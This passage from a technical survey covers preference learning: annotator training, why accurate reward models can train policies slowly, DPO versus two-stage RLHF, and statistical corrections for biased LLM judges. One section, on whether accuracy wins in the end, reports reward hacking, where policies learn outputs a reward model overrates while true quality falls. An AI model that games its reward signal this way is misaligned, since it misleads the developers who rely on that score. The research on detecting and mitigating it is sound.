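| Question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

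Regret predicted the answers of every control group better than partial return did, which supports the earlier finding that regret better describes how people naturally choose. Because their answers already fit regret better, there was less room to move people towards it. Changing only a few words moved them about ten points towards partial return.

Uneven exclusions make the training results less certain than they look. The researchers excluded 9 of 19 controls and 9 of 19 people trained on partial return, mainly for failing to understand the task, but only 1 of 11 people trained on regret. Some of the difference between the regret group and the controls may therefore come from these exclusions rather than from the training.

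People trained to follow the partial return model gave answers that matched it well, but the rewards learned from those answers were often poor. The comparisons included too few useful pairs with early endings, and adding 50 artificial pairs improved the results. Training people to follow a human model removes the mismatch but does not supply information missing from that kind of preference.

Training annotators shifts some of the work from the computer to them. Studies with training took about twice as long as those without and cost the researchers twice as much. People who learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return, and their answers moved no closer to the regret model.

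One objection is that this changes the data to suit the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people express what they want. They also argue that the training did not simply teach people the reward better, because people's answers would then have fitted both models better, which did not happen.

This reply is reasonable for an experiment in which the researchers assigned the reward. If people were answering from their own values, nobody could check whether the training had distorted their answers. The people trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. If annotators follow a rule against their own judgment, their answers will fit the model very well, and that fit will hide whatever the rule leaves out.

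The objection is weaker against changing the question. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide what to compare, so it isn't neutral either. Asking about outcomes and asking about decisions are both legitimate ways to learn about the same reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. In the lottery example, people asked about outcomes would say they prefer winning to losing, and people asked about decisions would say that buying the ticket was a mistake.

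## Accurate reward models that train language models poorly

Developers of language models mostly keep the Bradley–Terry model and focus on building a reward model that ranks answers as people do. Here, fidelity is how well the reward model reproduces people's rankings, and inference is the training that uses the reward model. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still provide almost no useful signal for that training.

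Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how an accurate reward model can train a language model poorly in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) asked when it is better to do without a reward model in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Both papers use simple models of human choice. Razin and colleagues use an existing scoring model in place of people, and Shi and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry throughout. Their results therefore bear on how much fidelity to human preferences helps a training method, but they do not test richer models of people.

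### Training with and without a reward model

The two-stage pipeline starts from comparisons in which people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for some prompt x. The first stage fits a reward model r by minimising the average of

−log logistic( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

which makes people's choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. The second stage trains the policy π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

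where the answers y come from π, and π_ref is the language model as it was before this stage. The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from π_ref, as measured by the KL divergence. Developers usually do this by policy gradient, which samples answers and adjusts the policy to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, much as contrastive preference learning does for robots. It uses the fact that the second stage has a known solution:

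π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r shows that every policy implies a reward, equal to λ·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the implied reward into the first-stage loss gives the DPO loss, which *DDO-RM* (2026) states in an equivalent form:

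−log logistic( λ·log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − λ·log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

With λ = 0.1, a policy that predicts a 73% preference for y⁺ must have raised the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Small changes at each of several hundred tokens are enough to produce this factor, because they multiply.

### A perfect ranking that is nearly flat

The accuracy of a reward model is the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the same order as the true reward. Most benchmarks for reward models measure this. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are:

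Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − average score )² ]

where the answers y, and the average, come from the policy in training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them and on which answers the policy tends to write.

Suppose a policy gives three answers, each a third of the time:

| | True reward | Flat model | Steep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
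| Fair answer | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad answer | −1 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.67 | 0.00007 | 0.67 |

Policy gradient pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability times the gap between its score and the average. These pushes are tiny under the flat model, so the true reward at first rises 50 times as fast under the steep model, even though the steep model ranks the bad answer above the fair one.

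Multiplying the flat model's scores by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help with a reward model that is steep on some prompts and flat on others, or one that gives high scores only to answers the policy almost never writes. Real training also estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When the true gradient is tiny, the estimate is mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards enlarges the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

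### How flatness slows training

Razin and colleagues prove that the time t needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount satisfies

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to any reward used to measure progress, including the true one, and it holds with or without the KL penalty.

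Earlier work showed that low reward variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could still grow quickly, so this did not guarantee slow training. The new step in the proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient stays small for a long time.

The bound can't be used to predict how long a real run will take. The constant C is inversely proportional to the square of the maximum answer length, so a maximum of 512 tokens alone divides it by about 260,000. C also depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, which can change during training. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training either, because the bound only limits how fast training can be.

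Another theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. For any starting policy of this kind, the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise under some perfectly accurate reward model but rises quickly under some very inaccurate one. With the inaccurate model, the time needed is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of one particular good answer.

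The inaccurate model gives that good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers of differing quality, it can correctly rank only the 999 pairs that include the good answer, out of 499,500. Its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but training with it quickly makes the good answer more probable.

The fast model works because its one confident judgment is correct, not because it is otherwise inaccurate. A model that was equally confident about a terrible answer would train the language model very badly. The full theorem shows that, for almost any pair of accuracy levels, some reward models at each level train quickly and others slowly, so a developer can't choose a reward model by accuracy alone.

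### Experiments with learned reward models

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five new reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy instead of a public dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which didn't change the ranking of answers to each prompt. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

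| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

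Training on the flattened model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, which together made one pass through the prompts, training on a learned proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself. The gap was larger in a similar experiment with a one-billion-parameter policy.

In this substitution test, replacing the learned reward with the true one removed all of the reward model's error, but the policy still did worse for a while because the true reward differed less between the policy's answers. As with Wainwright's approximate predictions, the correct component was not the best one for the method that used it.

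After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the dataset's. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are weak evidence that accuracy is harmful, since there were only a handful of reward models and one was built to be accurate but have low reward variance.

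The correlation between variance and the true gain also fell in other settings. It was 0.41 for a one-billion-parameter policy. When that policy had first been trained on the same data as the reward models, it was 0.26, perhaps because the learned reward models then had similar variances.

In another set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the gain in true reward after two epochs. The number in each heading is the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark.

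| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4) | Tulu-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

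The best reward model differed among the three smaller policies. The theory predicts that this can happen, because a reward model may separate the answers that one policy tends to write but give nearly equal scores to those of another. For all three larger policies, however, the reward model with the highest benchmark score performed best, though its lead on the last of them was within the margin of error. The case against accuracy benchmarks is therefore weaker for the larger policies, and even those are small by current standards.

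RM-Gemma-2B shows that high variance is not enough either. It had the highest variance for every policy, and each policy improved most on the training score when trained with it. But it produced the smallest true gain for four of the six policies.

### Does accuracy win in the end?

These runs were short, and longer ones might favour the accurate model. Given enough training, a policy will learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the score usually keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. DPO shows a similar decline, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, and fitted a law for how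 the true reward changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Beyond a certain KL divergence, the true reward can plateau or fall.

Razin and colleagues likewise found that in longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. They also found that accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence. So a steep and moderately accurate reward model may do better when computing time is what limits training, but accuracy matters more when the limit is how far the policy can safely move from its starting point.

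When a system uses the reward model just to pick the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose. The flat model in the three-answer example would be ideal for selecting answers, although it would be terrible for training.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't always decide the outcome of a very long run, either. In the same example, the steep model misorders only the two worse answers, which a fully trained policy avoids anyway. With λ = 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used, the best policy gives the good answer almost every time under the steep model but only 40% of the time under the flat one. Longer training doesn't raise the 40%, because the flat model's small gains in reward don't offset a larger KL penalty.

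Errors do the most harm when they favour bad answers that optimisation can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the effect of a proxy's errors depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours, and that an imperfect proxy need not produce the usual rise and fall. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors help. Policy gradient can stall for an arbitrarily long time when probability shifts to a mediocre answer with a middling score, so scoring that answer too low can speed up progress towards a good one.

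Flatness can be desirable later in training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links a flat optimum at the end of training to a more accurate reward model in that region, and reports that steering towards flat regions works better than a KL penalty. A narrow peak at the end may be a flaw in the reward model. This is compatible with the results of Razin and colleagues, whose bound concerns flatness at the start, when a policy needs a slope to leave its starting point.

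The slow start is a form of optimisation error, so a better optimiser could remove it. Natural policy gradient would in theory, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the language model, so changing the prompts is more practical. A prompt provides no signal if every sampled answer to it gets the same reward. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop such prompts or sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

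### When DPO beats the two-stage pipeline

Slow optimisation is one reason to consider DPO, which needs no policy gradient. Shi and colleagues at first set that advantage aside by assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. The remaining differences come from approximation error, meaning that the networks may be unable to represent the right answer. A reward class is the set of rewards that a reward model can represent, and a policy class is the set of policies that a policy model can represent. Shi and colleagues judge the trained policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

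| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Tie: both methods find the best policy | DPO wins or ties |
| **Policy class does not** | The two-stage pipeline wins or ties | Tie if the classes are equivalent; otherwise either can win |

An example with three answers shows how each method can fail. Answers a and b each have a true reward of 1, and answer c has a true reward of 0. A restricted network has to score c halfway between a and b. The starting policy chooses each answer a third of the time.

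When the restriction applies only to the policy, the two-stage pipeline learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the restriction allows. With λ = 0.1, that policy almost always gives a, or almost always gives b, and gives c less than 0.01% of the time. DPO instead fits the policy to the comparisons. People choose a over b as often as b over a, so DPO gives them equal scores, which forces c to have the same score. The policy therefore stays at its starting point and gives c, the worthless answer, a third of the time, even with unlimited data.

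If the restriction applies only to the reward model, that model fails in the same way and gives all three answers the same score, so the second stage has nothing to optimise and the policy does not change. DPO, with its unrestricted policy, learns to avoid c.

When both classes are too small but equivalent, the two methods learn the same reward and end with the same policy. If one class is larger, the method that uses it can do better or worse than the other. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers, can outperform both methods when the classes are equivalent, but it cannot always close the gap when only the policy class is too small.

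*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where a policy class that is too small leads to an even worse result. DPO lowers the true reward below that of the starting policy, while the two-stage pipeline would have raised it. Changing only how often each pair of answers appears in the data can make DPO succeed.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too small for its task. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to what the rest of the answer is likely to be worth, which depends on both the reward and the original language model. This may explain why developers have been able to use reward models much smaller than their policies, such as a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

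They tested the cases on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) using online DPO. The two-stage pipeline did better when they froze half of the policy's layers. DPO did better when they trained only the reward model's last block and output layer, and also when they applied both restrictions. They cite larger studies by other researchers with the same pattern, in which two-stage training did better with a good reward model and DPO did better with a weak one.

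### When comparisons are scarce

With limited data, estimation error can separate the methods even if both classes contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues consider a reward that could depend on d features but really depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward differences is of order

d / n for DPO, and k·log(d) / n for sparse reward learning

where sparse reward learning looks for a reward that uses at most k features. DPO cannot take the same shortcut. When the policy chooses the first token, it must allow for the value of what may follow, and that value can depend on all d features even when the reward does not.

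For example, let d be 1,000, k be 50 and n be 10 million. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.0001 for DPO and 0.000035 for sparse reward learning, about a third as much. This k is realistic, since earlier work that Shi and colleagues cite found that an effective reward model needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If people cared about only five of the 1,000 features, the error for sparse reward learning would be about 1/29 of DPO's.

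The advantage is harder to obtain than these figures suggest. The method with the smaller error has to find the best set of 50 features out of 1,000, and there are more than 10⁸⁴ such sets. Shi and colleagues also analyse a method that is fast enough to run, but its guaranteed error is of order √(k·log(d)/n), or about 0.006 here, which is far worse than DPO's. It may do better in practice than its guarantee. The proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only when n is at least of order d², and at that size the fast method's guaranteed error is always larger than d/n.

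The task in the proof is also artificial. Every answer has two tokens, both methods already know the right parameters for the second token, and the comparisons use only answers that repeat the same token. A smaller reward error also doesn't guarantee a better policy. With the numbers above, and again ignoring constants, the two-stage policy could fall short of the best policy by up to 0.19 under the bounds, while DPO's worst-case shortfall is at least 0.1.

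Shi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2-large is more direct evidence. They trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of either which answer was better or which was safer. As the data became scarcer, the reward models did better than the rewards implied by the DPO policies for both kinds of judgment. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training comparisons, so the difference probably came from how well they generalised.

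## Correcting an automated judge

Developers also use language models as judges to grade far more answers than people could read. The simplest way to report the result is to count the answers the judge accepts, which assumes that people would have given the same verdicts. A correction replaces that assumption with a model of how the judge's verdicts differ from people's. This difference has to be estimated using human labels, and the estimate has its own error. When verdicts are yes or no, the error from leaving the judge uncorrected and the error from estimating the correction have formulas in the same units, so one can calculate how many human labels the correction needs to break even.

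### Error rates

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it accepts an answer people consider correct. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it rejects an answer people consider wrong. If a share θ of the answers is really correct, the judge accepts a share

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

The first term counts the correct answers it accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones it lets through. Collecting the terms in θ gives

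p = θ·J + (1 − q₀), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, such as a judge that accepts everything. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / Ĵ

The hats mark estimates. p̂ comes from the judge's verdicts, and the two error rates come from a smaller set of answers graded by both people and the judge. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

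The weak point is the division by J. When the true accuracy rises by one point, the judge's score rises by only J points, so the correction has to magnify every change in the score by 1/J, including changes due to chance. With n judged answers, and a labelled set containing m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, the variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

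The first term in the brackets comes from chance variation in the judge's score, and the other two come from estimating the error rates. The factor 1/J² multiplies all three, and it is 2.8 when J is 0.6, 11 when J is 0.3 and 100 when J is 0.1.

### How many labels the correction needs

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, so J is 0.6. The judge grades 1,000 answers, and people and the judge both grade another m answers of the same kind.

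The judge accepts 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the answers, which is 8 points too low however many it grades. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the options compare as follows:

- **Raw judge:** 0.08² + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 = 0.00664.
- **Correction with known error rates:** (0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) / 0.6² = 0.00065.
- **Correction with estimated error rates:** 0.00065 + 0.444/m. About 70% of the labelled answers are correct, so the last two terms in the brackets add up to 0.16/m, and 0.16/0.36 is 0.444.

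If the error rates were known, the correction would reduce the raw judge's error by 0.00598, the human-model error. Estimating the rates from m labels adds 0.444/m, the inference error. The two are equal at about 74 labels, so the correction improves on the raw judge only with more. If people label some of the 1,000 answers rather than additional ones, part of the chance variation cancels and the threshold drops to about 65. Both thresholds are probably a little higher in practice, because the variance formula is a large-sample approximation that slightly underestimates the variance with so few labels.

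A team with 74 human labels would do better to ignore the judge and average the labels. The variance of that average is 0.7 × 0.3 / m, or 0.21/m. The average beats the raw judge from 32 labels onwards, and it beats the correction for every m, since 0.21 is less than 0.444. With 74 labels, the typical error is about 5 points for the average and 8 for the correction. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to assess the judge and ignores their direct evidence about the model.

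A more accurate judge reverses this. If the judge classifies both correct and incorrect answers with accuracy q, and the number of judged answers is unlimited, the correction's variance is q(1 − q) / ((2q − 1)²·m). For θ = 0.7, this equals θ(1 − θ)/m when q = 0.87. The required q is lowest, at 0.85, when half the answers are correct, and rises to 0.93 when 90% are.

Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They used comparisons involving an older model, Alpaca-13B. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Newer judges should meet this standard more often where answers are clearly right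 or wrong. They may still struggle on Chatbot Arena, because users disagree with one another and no judge can match every vote.

### Giving the judge a smaller weight

Nobody has to choose between the correction and the human labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ for the size of the adjustment:

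θ̂ = ȳ + λ·(p̂ₙ − p̂ₘ)

Here ȳ is the share of the m labelled answers that people accept, p̂ₘ is the share of the same m answers that the judge accepts, and p̂ₙ is the share it accepts of the n answers that only it has graded. A judge that is too strict is equally strict in both groups, so its bias cancels for any λ. The difference between p̂ₙ and p̂ₘ then shows whether the labelled answers happened to be better or worse than usual.

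A weight of 0 gives the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a weight of 1/J gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, 1/J is 1.67. The weight with the lowest variance is

λ\* = Cov(human label, judge's verdict) / [ (1 + m/n) · Var(judge's verdict) ]

With 100 labels, the best weight is 0.126 / (1.1 × 0.2356), or 0.49. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore gives the judge more than three times its best weight. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points. The last column assumes the best weight is known.

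| Human labels | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen | Human labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.1 | 13.6 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 75 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

With 100 human labels, adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts helps about as much as adding 41 more human labels. This is useful, but far less than you might expect from 1,000 verdicts.

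As J falls to zero, so does the covariance, and PPI++ becomes the average of the human labels, while the Rogan–Gladen weight grows without limit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that even ordinary PPI has a strictly lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen. It also proves that when verdicts are yes or no, no estimator in a broad, standard class improves on PPI++.

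In practice λ has to be estimated from the same few labels, which brings back some inference error. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that PPI++ does at least as well as the labels alone, but their proof covers only large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few of them, and its software reports no judge-based statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels.

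### Labels from a different set of answers

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction, not shown in the table, is that it uses the judge's error rates, which can carry over to a new set of answers with a different share of correct ones. The average gap between human labels and verdicts generally can't, because it depends on that share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that model the judge's error rates from methods that, like PPI, treat the judge as a black box.

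Lee and colleagues simulated this with a judge that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Half of the new answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. When that share was 25%, the human labels alone gave an estimate of 25%, ordinary PPI gave 40% on average, and Rogan–Gladen gave the right figure of 50%. A team that wants to reuse old labels may therefore do well to accept Rogan–Gladen's higher variance.

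In another test, on six Chatbot Arena models, the correction used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the error rates and moved all six estimated win rates closer to the truth. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

More accurate win rates did not always give a better ranking. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the right order, over 100 random splits of the data.

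| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's win rates were biased, but its ranking was already mostly right. A judge with the same error rates for every model ranks the models correctly as long as J is positive, because p then rises with θ. The ranking then has little human-model error to remove, and estimating separate error rates for each model adds noise that can swap adjacent models. The correction helped when there were four times as many labels. The comparison does not include a ranking based only on the labelled human votes, which might have done better than either method, given how the judges performed in the variance test.

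### Sharing one correction between two models

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to estimate a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. When two models A and B share a correction, the specificity terms cancel and the estimated difference in accuracy is

(p̂_B − p̂_A) / Ĵ

The shared correction divides the difference between the models' scores by a positive number, so it can't change the sign. If the raw judge scores the wrong model higher, the corrected scores will too, by a larger margin.

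Suppose A is 70% accurate and B is 75% accurate. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 on A's answers and both 0.8 on B's, perhaps because B writes more clearly. It accepts 56% of A's answers and 65% of B's, a raw difference of 9 points. J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.3 when estimated on A's answers. Dividing the raw difference by this J gives a corrected difference of 30 points, although the true difference is 5.

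Fiedler found this in a simulation with a true difference of 5 points. Fiedler kept J at 0.3 for the first model and raised it step by step for the second. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw judge, and its confidence intervals contained the truth less often.

The same paper tests the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and a judge read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, to decide whether it led to the right choice. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models, and the separate corrections used twice as many.

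| Subject | Truth | Raw judge | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw judge put it well behind. The shared correction more than doubled that error, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. It rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, because the judge was assessing the reasoning and the answer key records only the final choice, but the correction still counts them as judge errors.

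Separate corrections removed the false confidence in biology but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the sign right but not the size, and its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly missed the true value. Its formula gives the judge a weight of only about 0.05 on Gemma's answers, so this error probably came mostly from which questions happened to be in the labelled third.

The raw judge did well in law by luck. It rated the models at 72% and 70% when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%, so it overrated both by about 39 points, and the errors cancelled in the difference between them.

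Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. A large difference is a clear warning, as in biology, but a small one is weaker evidence that the comparison is sound. In mathematics, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a definite lead when the models were practically tied. The check also needs labels for both models, which removes most of the savings from sharing a correction.

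### A taste for elaborate answers

An error rate is an average, and a judge's mistakes may consistently favour some answers over others. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, one more elaborately worded than the other, and it preferred the elaborate one every time.

An obvious correction is to add this taste to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate it along with the quality of each answer:

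P(a over b) = logistic( θ_a − θ_b + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ )

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the strength of the preference for elaborate answers. The last term, κ, is a preference for whichever answer comes first.

Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons can't determine c. Choose any number δ, add δ·x to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c. The expression inside the brackets becomes

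(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)·(x_a − x_b) + κ

The terms in δ cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same for every possible pair. Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one unit. The elaborate answer could be one unit better with no bias, the two could be equally good with a bias of one unit, or the elaborate answer could be one unit worse with a bias of two. More answers and comparisons don't help, because the same shift works for all of them. As with the impossibility result for planners, the data fit every division between what is valued and how the judge errs. The position preference κ doesn't have this problem, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

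The result is exact, and it held in real data. Xu and colleagues took 48 sets of real verdicts, moved c away from its estimate and refitted the qualities each time. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Software that fits this model still returns a value for c, because it uses a prior that pulls c and the qualities towards zero. Apart from some shrinkage, the prior attributes to bias any part of apparent quality that varies with elaboration, which amounts to assuming that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. The estimate of c looks like a measurement of the judge's bias but depends on that assumption.

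### When the assumption pays

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on data built to satisfy the assumption. They created sets of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Exactly five answers in each set contained only true statements, and the rest included false ones. They then added authoritative phrases with no content to about half of the answers, chosen regardless of quality. They measured top-k recall, which here is the share of the five best answers that appeared in the judge's top five.

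| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant on their own, because the other three judges were tested on three to five sets each. Averaged over the five judges, the gain was 0.24 and clearly significant. A much simpler method, which removes the part of the scores that length predicts, worked equally well.

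Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five of the best answers without help, so the correction could not improve their recall. It lowered recall from 0.93 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, and from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge with no bias. The simulated judge had no human-model error to remove, so its whole seven-point loss came from error in estimating a bias it did not have.

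The losses can be larger when elaborate answers are better, because the correction then subtracts real quality. In simulations with a biased judge, the correction's benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually became a loss. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, and was low when the judge's bias was weak or there were few answers to rank. A single cut-off would therefore be unreliable, and nobody can calculate the correlation without already knowing the answers' quality.

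On real data, correcting the judge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On SummEval, a collection of summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers, it lowered recall from 0.58 to 0.52, but this is weaker evidence because Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4 and may reflect the same preference for detail. In one group of LLMBar pairs, where the worse answer was written to look attractive, a correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. That correction was fitted to human labels, which provide information that the judge's comparisons lack.

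### Trusted labels and paired versions

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. The easier one to set up uses a few trusted comparisons, from people or a much stronger judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

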